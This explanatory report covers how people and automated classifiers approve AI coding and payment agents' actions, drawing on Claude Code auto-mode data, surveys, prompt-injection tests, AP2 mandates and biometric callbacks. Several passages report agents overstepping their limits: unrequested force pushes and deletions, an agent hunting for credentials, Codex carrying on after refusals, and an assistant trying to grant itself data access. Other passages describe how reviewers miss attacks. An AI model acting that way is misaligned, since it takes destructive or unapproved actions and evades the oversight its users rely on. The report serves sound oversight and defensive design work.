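A person who has to approve an irreversible action can prevent a mistake only by reading the request. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people respond to such requests in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and until August 2026 it normally showed a permission prompt before doing either. Anthropic has since replaced most of these prompts with an automated reviewer, a separate AI classifier that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions, and calls this arrangement auto mode.

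The change took about seven months. In March 2026, Anthropic gave customers on its Team plan a preview of auto mode. The launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented the mode as a safer alternative to turning off all permission checks. An administrator had to approve its use first, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen another default, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had announced a week earlier. An update of 22 October extended the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week.

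### How people answer permission prompts

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, they accepted 97%. These rates are hard to interpret because most commands are harmless, and if 97 out of 100 commands are safe, a perfectly attentive person will also approve 97%.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program permits almost everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

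Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the agent's next stop.

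The interruptions are weak evidence that users are checking for safety, though Anthropic takes them as a sign of active monitoring. Users who still get prompts can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The data also come from one company's product, and Claude itself classified the reasons.

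Surveys suggest people's attention varies a lot from one request to the next. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. About three quarters were more careful when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

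*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers who review an agent's code carefully are also more careful about approving its actions. Of the 203 developers surveyed, 105 carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Among these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because an action may leave no trace in the code. While writing a good checkout page for an online shop, an agent can also send the shop's customer list to an outside service.

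Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and see more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The habits are self-reported, and the survey can't establish what caused them. Still, it gives little reason to expect warnings about incidents to make users read the prompts.

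Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without review, including destructive commands and reading secrets. They may be more careful in general, or people may look more closely at a prompt when it shows something concrete to check.

### Three tiers and two stages

Auto mode doesn't send every action to the reviewer. Anthropic describes three tiers:

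1. **Safe tools.** The agent can read and search files without a check, because these tools can't change anything. Claude Code also applies the user's own rules at this point, but it suspends broad ones such as permission to run any Python program.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can change files in the folder it is working on, since the user can review those changes later with version control.
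3. **Everything else.** The reviewer checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, changes to files elsewhere on the computer and the start of any helper agents.

If the potter used Claude Code for her shop, it could change the page colours without a check, but a command to publish the site would go to the reviewer. The agent can also read files without a check, and some may contain passwords, so the reviewer has to catch any misuse of them afterwards. The reviewer's rules also forbid the agent from searching for other credentials to use, the kind of improvisation that led to the PocketOS deletion.

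The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a single yes or no, and Anthropic has tuned it to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer that a deletion is fine, and text from a malicious web page can't reach the reviewer directly. A separate filter scans tool results for prompt injections and adds a warning for the agent. A drawback of withholding this information is that if the agent cancels a job the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

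The hardest part is deciding what the user has agreed to. In Anthropic's design, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion. Under the current rules in Anthropic's *permission modes*, an approval normally covers one action, and a user who wants to lift a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, that detail is the branch.

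Users can also add restrictions in conversation. If the potter writes "don't publish until I've checked the prices", the reviewer should block publication until she lifts the restriction. But in a long session, Claude Code shortens the earlier conversation to save space, and her message may disappear. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Some runs, such as automated jobs at night, have no user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended those runs at the same thresholds. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. Users can view a list of recent blocks and approve an action there so the agent can retry it.

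### The March tests

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%, so the second stage removed most of the false alarms.

The full system also let more dangerous actions through than the first stage alone. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent tried to do something harmful that the user hadn't authorised. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of these, while the full system missed 17%, or about nine. In a separate set of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the share missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

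The reviewer missed nine of 52 overreaching actions, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. That interval covers only the uncertainty due to chance. Anthropic found the 52 cases in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. An independent stress test on tasks with ambiguous instructions reported a much higher miss rate.

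In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had approved the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the reviewer treated this as consent to a force push. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each rewrite outweighed its benefits.

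The March figures also help explain when the potter would see a prompt again. If false alarms occurred at random in 0.4% of calls, 20 of them would take about 5,000 calls, and three in a row would almost never happen. A return to manual prompts therefore usually has a persistent cause, such as an agent that keeps trying something dangerous or a reviewer that doesn't recognise a storage service the company uses every day. Anthropic considers this kind of missing information the usual cause. A person can quickly fill the gap, so this is a sensible point to ask one.

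But three attempts also give a dangerous action three chances to get through. If the reviewer missed each one independently with a probability of 17%, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^3 \approx 0.43$$

This is probably too pessimistic, because similar attempts are likely to get similar verdicts and Claude Code instructs the agent not to work around a block. Agents do look for other routes, though. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex. The agent stopped asking and carried on, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals. Salerno and colleagues argue that tools should let users specify whether they are ruling out one command or a whole approach.

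### One dangerous command among the prompts

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

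Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

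Using both the person and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, 800 more than the person alone and 6 more than the reviewer alone. Adding the person to the reviewer would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A second check is most useful when it catches mistakes that the first misses. Here, testers and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands, apparently because some were hard for both to recognise. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer, rather than 6.

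The results also fit approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's performance didn't change with session length. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so some of the decline could have another cause. For example, the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

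Anthropic ran this study on its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working on someone else's code in a test environment, where they could reasonably assume that nothing would go badly wrong. The potter would probably look harder at a command that could delete her own shop. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Their 13.6% is best taken as a measure of how people click through prompts in work that isn't theirs. It doesn't show how well an engineer reviews a single important command.

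The study also used clearly dangerous commands, and the reviewer still allowed 116 of them. In March, by contrast, it typically failed when the user's own words made a harmful action look authorised. The August result is weak evidence of how people compare with the reviewer in those cases, where users have the advantage of knowing what they meant.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, rating how much harm each had caused and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Actions counted as seriously harmful if they were at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

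This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users were not assigned to a mode. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, such as changing live systems. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its rate of harm would look lower even if the number of accidents was the same. The figures are consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment is better evidence.

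### Codex and deliberate attacks

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex a month after Anthropic's preview. Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval only for actions outside it. Users previously chose between approving actions frequently and giving Codex full access without approval, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers the approval requests. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox or its limits. Claude Code users can also combine auto mode with a sandbox, but they have to set one up.

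The sandbox still confines harmful commands that run inside it, but it doesn't protect against an action that the reviewer wrongly allows outside it.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare the two products. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, or 720 attempts per model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with Auto-review, followed the attacker's instructions in 42 attempts (5.83%).

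These results depend much more on the models than on the reviewers, so they are not a reliable ranking of the reviewers. With all permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and no reviewer. Auto-review and the sandbox together therefore prevented more than two thirds of the attacks on Codex that would otherwise have succeeded. The comparison is also limited because Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

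Attacks written to get past Claude Code's reviewer succeeded more often. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer originally missed 12% of them, but missed 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Anthropic hadn't seen some of the test set before, so the improvement wasn't limited to attacks it already knew.

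### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code users can ask for a plan before the agent starts work. The agent explores the project and writes the plan, but can't edit the code until the user approves it. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

More plans than commands probably need changing, since the agent has just had to guess what the user wants. Rejecting a plan is also more useful. The menu in Claude Code offers "No, keep planning", which lets the user explain what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for a better draft. Refusing a command often just sends the agent looking for another way to do the same thing. The thirteenfold difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't mean that people give plans thirteen times as much attention.

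A plan also raises questions that the user is well placed to answer. The potter knows whether she wants to sell abroad and how much she can spend on hosting, but she may not know whether a particular shell command will delete her database.

Developers' own reasons for stepping in support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues found that 65% intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% because it changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Similarly, in Anthropic's usage data, Claude most often paused to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval accounted for 11%.

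So there is a good case for asking people about goals and methods and leaving most routine commands to software. Many developers also want the agent to check with them if it departs from the plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 59% of those who had stepped in when an agent changed too much wanted this, compared with 34% of the others. In an experiment that Salerno and colleagues summarise, 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the final result.

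Approving a plan in Claude Code can also have a larger effect than the user expects. The usual first option approves the plan and starts auto mode, which lets the agent work without further routine prompts. The user can instead choose to approve each edit by hand. Shift+Tab normally changes the permission mode, but it approves the plan if the approval menu is open, so someone trying to switch to a stricter mode could start the work by accident.

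### Production changes and messages to other people

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. If the same held for the earlier shop example, the 12 approvals would fall to one or two, and with five-minute waits the job would take about 47 minutes instead of 100. Each check by the reviewer adds a short delay, mostly for shell commands and network requests.

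Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March, it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Its own study found that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but those people were answering a stream of mostly harmless prompts. An engineer about to change a live database knows that the next few commands matter, and may also know facts that the automated reviewer lacks, such as which customers use the database at that hour. Nobody has yet published a comparison of people and the automated reviewer under those conditions.

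Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each tool call by hand when he works on production systems. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode but returns to manual review when the agent comments on a colleague's code. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Vorwerck selected satisfied customers, so their experience isn't typical, but they all keep a person involved in actions that affect a live system or other people, which are also the hardest to undo.

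Unlike switching auto mode off, Magnussen's approach doesn't rely on the user remembering to act. Anthropic lets users write an "ask" rule that always produces a prompt for certain commands. The potter could write one for publishing the shop and leave everything else to the reviewer. She would then get a single prompt for an important decision, instead of having to notice it among dozens.

However, a command that matches an ask rule appears to go only to the person and not to the reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer caught far more than the person did, so removing it from the most dangerous commands would reduce safety if the user approved them without reading. It would be safer for the reviewer to check these commands first and for the person to decide on the ones it allows.

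Users can also write too many ask rules. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some participants wrote rules in advance about which consequences they would accept. These rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions during the day, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

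## Approvals a person signs: agent payments and security-key callbacks

When a user answers a permission prompt in Claude Code, only Claude Code needs the answer. In a payment, the seller, the card network and the bank all rely on the buyer's approval, but none of them saw her give it. If an agent does the buying, they need proof of her approval that they can check themselves and that the agent couldn't have forged.

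A person can provide this proof before the agent starts, by signing limits it must stay within. Or the system can ask her to approve a single action when the agent is about to take it. The best-documented design for signing limits is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. In April 2026, Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which let people log in with a device instead of a password.

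### Checkout and payment mandates

AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay, and within what limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the seller. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment. The agent shows it to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the user's card details. The card network and the seller's payment processor may also receive it.

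Both kinds of mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits but doesn't specify a purchase. A closed mandate authorises one finished cart at its final price. It includes a hash of the cart, a code that changes if anyone alters the contents, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different cart.

Older articles use different names for the mandates. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* describes an "intent mandate" for the user's request and a "cart mandate" for the exact item and price. In version 0.2, which Google released when it gave the protocol away, open mandates roughly replaced the intent mandate, and the closed checkout mandate roughly replaced the cart mandate.

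### With the user present, and without her

Suppose the potter wants two concert tickets and has her phone with her when the agent is ready to pay. The purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the seller signs it.
2. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that cart.
3. A trusted surface shows her both. This is a screen run by ordinary software, with no AI model involved.
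4. She approves, for example with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The seller checks the checkout mandate against the cart and takes the payment.
7. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

This is effectively a callback. It is also close to an ordinary online checkout, which could often replace it, according to the documentation.

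Version 0.2 added purchases made while the user is away. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Before the potter leaves, the agent repeats its understanding of her request, and she approves open mandates on the trusted surface. These contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the sale opens, the agent fills a cart, signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones she signed. The credential provider and the seller check that the purchase stays within her limits.

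AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every AI model as a potential attacker. A malicious web page might still cause the agent to choose bad seats, but the signed limits cap the worst-case impact.

The trusted surface can belong to a bank, a phone's operating system or the company that provides the agent. In the last case, the company may sign the mandates with its own key, which it has to keep out of the agent's reach. Sellers and banks then have to trust that the company really asked the user.

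### Two tickets at up to 150 dollars each

The potter tells her agent to buy two tickets at up to 150 dollars each, and leaves for a market. The agent finds two at 148 dollars each, plus a 9-dollar order fee, for a total of 305 dollars. She would probably be pleased with this offer, but her agent can't pay for it.

AP2 doesn't define a limit on the price of each item. AP2's amount range applies to the final total, so the agent has turned "150 each" into 300 dollars for the order. The offer comes to

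$$2 \times 148 + 9 = 305 > 300$$

The credential provider makes this check, along with the card network if it takes part, and refuses to release a payment token. The seller has no reason to object, because AP2's standard checkout limits cover only the items and the seller. The agent receives an error and can either try a cheaper pair of tickets or ask the potter to approve the 305-dollar purchase herself.

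Different wording would have produced a different result. The last column of this table shows a second offer, with tickets at 200 and 90 dollars and the same 9-dollar fee.

| Limit the potter signs | 148 + 148 + 9 = 305 | 200 + 90 + 9 = 299 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 dollars in total | Refused | Allowed |
| 320 dollars in total, to leave room for fees | Allowed | Allowed |
| 150 dollars per ticket, fees extra (not in the standard) | Allowed | Refused |

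The 300-dollar limit on the total blocks the offer she would have accepted and allows the other, whose ticket costs 50 dollars more than the price she gave. Raising the limit to 320 dollars fixes only the first mistake.

Developers can define new kinds of limit, such as a price per ticket. But a company that doesn't recognise a limit has to treat it as failed, and may then ask for the user's direct approval. Until sellers support the new limit, a more precise mandate could cause more interruptions than a rough one.

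Instructions about quality are harder still. In an example from the AP2 documentation, a user wants two tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The standard limit on items is a list of product identifiers, so the agent has to translate "close to the main stage" into particular tickets before the user signs. If the request doesn't name a specific product, the seller can require the user to come back and confirm.

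Developers and credential providers could also confuse cents with dollars. AP2 defines the maximum in whole cents, so 300 dollars is 30000, but an example in the documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who copied that style and entered 300 would let the agent spend only three dollars. A credential provider that read 30000 as dollars would let it spend 100 times the intended amount. The trusted surface should show the potter the limit in plain words, such as "300 dollars in total, including fees", so that she might notice a mistake in the units or a bad translation of her request.

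The amount range also applies to each purchase separately, so a compromised agent could try to use the same mandate twice and spend up to 600 dollars on four tickets. The non-AI part of the agent's software has to prevent this. Credential providers and networks may reject the second purchase, but AP2 doesn't require them to. For purchases the user wants repeated, a mandate can set a frequency and an overall budget. That budget applies to the user's instruction, while the monthly limit in Stripe Projects applies to a provider.

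### What Verifiable Intent adds

Mastercard developed a related framework, Verifiable Intent, with Google and contributed it to the FIDO Alliance at the same time. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how users define and communicate their consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify it. The two overlap more than this suggests, because AP2's mandates are already signed and others can check them.

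The most useful addition is a fixed chain of signatures that runs from the card to the purchase. The draft of Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) has three layers for a purchase made in the user's absence:

1. The credential provider signs a record that links the user and her card to a key on her device. This record lasts about a year.
2. She signs her limits and the agent's key with the key on her device. This layer lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
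3. The agent signs the final purchase, and this signature lasts about five minutes.

If the buyer is present, she signs the final purchase herself in the second layer, and the agent only forwards it. In this case, the second layer lasts about 15 minutes.

With this chain, the potter's bank could trace the tickets back to her card without relying on the agent company's private logs. Each party receives only the information it needs, so the seller gets the cart details but doesn't have to learn that she would have paid 320 dollars.

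Verifiable Intent can enforce limits on amounts, payees and merchants, but product names, colours and sizes are only descriptive. If the agent buys the wrong size of shoe from the right shop at an acceptable price, the check on the user's limits won't stop the purchase, though the record might help her complain afterwards.

A 30-day authorisation also gives a compromised agent a long time to misuse it. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. If an agent had a one-hour mandate to buy tickets and the sale started two hours late, the mandate would expire before the agent could buy them.

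### When the buyer disputes the charge

Suppose the potter signs the 320-dollar limit, the agent pays 305 dollars, and she complains to her bank that she had said 150 dollars each. Whoever handles the dispute can combine the two mandates with their receipts, recompute the hash of the cart and confirm that all four records belong to the same purchase. The records would show that she approved a 320-dollar limit and that the agent stayed within it.

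Her complaint would look weak, even if it were true. The mandate contains the limit she approved on the trusted surface, but not her conversation with the agent. If the agent misunderstood her and she didn't notice the wrong limit on the screen, the records would make the agent's mistake look like her decision.

The evidence helps her more if a payment company makes the mistake. If she had signed a limit of 300 dollars and the payment of 305 dollars had gone through, the same records would show that the credential provider should have refused it.

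AP2 is meant to provide evidence that payment networks can use to develop their own liability rules, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss in either case. The specification also doesn't cover the dispute procedure, how long companies must keep the records or how an investigator retrieves them. If the seller has deleted its copy of the checkout mandate, the agent may have the only remaining copy.

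Mastercard's specification also excludes dispute resolution. Yet Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, promises in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the audit trail will let all parties resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". He made this claim while the company was still preparing to add the system to its payment service.

### A request to the approver's own device

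Limits are hard to set in advance for actions that are rare, very expensive or difficult to foresee. A company might let an agent pay routine invoices but want a manager to look at a 500,000-dollar transfer. IBM, the login company Auth0 and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys, promoted a design for such cases in March 2026:

1. An agent on IBM's watsonx.ai platform proposes an action.
2. Software checks the company's policy. Routine actions go ahead, while high-risk ones need a person.
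3. Auth0 sends a request directly to the authorised person, outside the agent's own connection. It uses Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard for asking someone to approve a request on a separate device.
4. The request shows the details, for example "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X."
5. The person approves or rejects it. For the riskiest actions, she approves by touching a YubiKey, Yubico's hardware key.

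Most of the protection depends on the second step. Suppose the policy requires a person's approval for transfers above $100,000 but applies that limit to each transfer separately. An agent could send $500,000 as ten payments of $50,000 without anyone being asked to approve them. Even an agent with no malicious intent might do this, for example by splitting the payment after getting an error. The limit therefore has to apply to the total of related payments.

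IBM calls the design "industry-first" and claims that it provides non-repudiation, meaning that the approver can't later deny having authorised the action. IBM provides no figures from companies using the design. A touch shows that someone was physically at the key. Unless the key also requires a PIN or a fingerprint, that person could be a colleague who borrowed it. A YubiKey has no screen, so the approver has to trust another device to show the right amount and recipient.

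### An approval the agent can't give itself

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes a test of an office assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to data. A tester mentioned that the data's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Although nobody had attacked the agent or told it to do so, within seconds it skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

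Vuppala concludes that "if the agent can click its own approve button, the record means nothing." Stripe's option for accepting terms, the confirmation field in Railway's tools, and claim links sent to an inbox the agent can read all have this problem. Touching a security key or scanning a face, by contrast, is a physical act that software can't perform on its own.

A strong approval method doesn't help if the agent can bypass it. In Vuppala's proposed design, the agent's connection can only check who has access, and a separate service holds the credential for changing access. That service makes a change only if the workflow's own records contain an approval. The PocketOS agent could have bypassed any callback of this kind because it had found a token that gave it direct access to the database.

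Vuppala recommends testing for this before release. The tester gives the agent a properly signed-in user and an urgent deadline, then lets it try to grant access without approval. The application should refuse, and the user's access shouldn't change.

### One action, for a limited time

A person's genuine approval can be applied to an action they didn't approve. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee who uses a face scan to approve an agent's purchase of replacement machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and delivery address. The face scan confirmed the employee's identity, but she hasn't approved the changed order.

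Tsipursky argues that the system should tie the approval to the transaction she saw and cancel it if anything important changes. One way to do this is to have her sign a hash of the transaction, as AP2 does with a cart. The service carrying out the action would then apply a rule like this:

$$\text{Execute} \iff H(a) = H(a_{\text{approved}}) \;\land\; t \le t_{\text{expiry}} \;\land\; \text{unused}$$

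Here $a$ is the action the agent now proposes, $H$ is the hash and $t$ is the current time. Changing the delivery address, or the price by even one cent, changes the hash, so the service refuses the order and the agent has to ask again. If small price changes are common, the employee could approve a maximum price instead, as long as the screen shows it clearly.

The expiry time prevents the agent from saving an approval for later. Tsipursky prefers a permission that lasts five minutes to one that stays active all afternoon without the user noticing. The last condition prevents the agent from making the same payment twice. It needs an exception for retries after a lost reply. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry returns the original tracking number, much as an idempotency key prevents a double charge.

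None of this helps if the employee doesn't read the screen. Tsipursky wants the screen to show the recipient, the exact change, the money at stake and the consequences, and to let the employee ask questions or pass the decision to someone else. He also suggests a simulation in which an agent quietly changes an important term, to see whether employees notice, but he reports no results from one. Anthropic's similar experiment with dangerous commands gives little reason for optimism. People who touch a key all day could also develop approval fatigue, just as people who click a button do.

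### When nobody answers

A callback may arrive when the approver is asleep or on holiday. The software then has to save the task's state and resume the task later, possibly after several days. An agent left running all that time would waste resources and might look for a way around the delay.

The request and the approval need separate time limits. If an agent asks for approval at 5 p.m. on Friday and the manager returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, she answers after 64 hours. If requests expire after a day, the agent has to start again. The request could safely stay open for a week and the approval could expire five minutes after she gives it, since the software is ready to act when she approves.

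A colleague may also have paid the invoice by hand on Saturday. Approving it on Monday could then cause a second payment, even though its details haven't changed, so the software should check the facts again just before it acts. In Vuppala's example, an employee called Emily asks for access to a customer's data. Before granting it, the system checks that she still works with that customer and that the approver still has the authority to decide. If Emily has moved to other work, the task pauses for review.

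If a request to approve a large transfer expires without an answer, refusing the transfer is usually the safest choice. But refusal can also cause problems. Without the data, Emily may go into her meeting with the customer the next day unprepared. Vuppala's agent tells her that the request is still waiting and offers a backup approver if company policy names one.

A system could also go ahead if nobody objects in time. This moves the person from in the loop to on the loop, and a manager who is on holiday counts as having agreed. That may be acceptable for a change that is easy to undo, but it is a poor rule for sending $500,000.

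The software also has to distinguish silence from refusal. The agent can reasonably ask the first manager's deputy if she hasn't answered, but not if she has said no, because the deputy could then approve an action she has already rejected.

### Speed and evidence

Signed limits let an agent work faster than callbacks do, because every callback adds a wait. Approving one mandate might take two minutes, but the user can do it before the agent begins. A five-minute wait hardly matters for a single large transfer, but a callback could come too late to buy concert tickets that sell out in three minutes.

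| | Limits signed in advance | Callback |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The limits, but not the final purchase | The exact action |
| Delay while the agent works | None, if the purchase fits the limits | Until someone answers |
| What the record can prove | The purchase fitted the limits she approved | She approved this action |
| Typical mistake | The limits don't match what she meant | She approves without reading, or doesn't answer |
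| Who has to support it | The seller and the payment companies | The system that carries out the action |

A callback produces better evidence about a single action than a mandate does, because the person saw the action itself. But if the company records only that someone pressed "approve", outsiders have to trust its log. The signatures on a mandate can be more useful in a dispute, since the bank and the seller can check them independently.

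The potter could benefit from using both. Her agent could buy anything under 300 dollars by itself and ask her about the 305-dollar offer, so that she makes one quick decision. AP2 already supports most of this, since the agent can ask her to sign a closed mandate for that cart. Her bank can also ask her to confirm an unusual payment in its app.

### Adoption by late 2026

Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent was a finished standard when the FIDO Alliance received them. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa was to review and develop both. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that AP2 0.2 has a pre-release version number.

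More than 60 companies were working with Google on AP2 when it launched, according to IBM, but they don't necessarily process payments with it. The sample programs in AP2's documentation use simulated payment companies, and the documentation still describes fully delegated purchases as something for the near future. AP2 is also optional within the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through AI services, and is active only when both the seller and the platform declare support for it. The announcements from Google and Mastercard don't give the number of real purchases made with signed mandates.

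Sellers may have to support several systems. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, was still developing its own way to share what a consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, September 2026) describes an effort to connect competing protocols. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one.

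Callbacks are easier to introduce because a company can add them to its own systems without persuading every seller and bank to take part. Several products were available by late 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*. Hypr's AgentPass keeps a company's tool credentials away from its agents and asks a human supervisor to approve sensitive operations with a passkey. Proof offers its x401 system through ChatGPT's app directory. When a participating website requests approval, the user reviews the action and confirms it biometrically, and the website can check the signed result. On 28 October, Oracle announced plans to let companies require a biometric check for sensitive agent operations, Tsipursky reports.

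These descriptions come largely from the companies that sell the products. They show that a business can now buy a callback system, but they don't include figures on how many approvals people give, how long agents wait or how often an approver stops a mistake.

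## Review of finished work: pull requests written by agents

Software teams often let an agent finish the whole job and then decide whether to accept the work, rather than stopping the agent just before it acts, as a callback does. An engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck that he started Claude Code at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests to review in the morning.

### Branches, pull requests and merging

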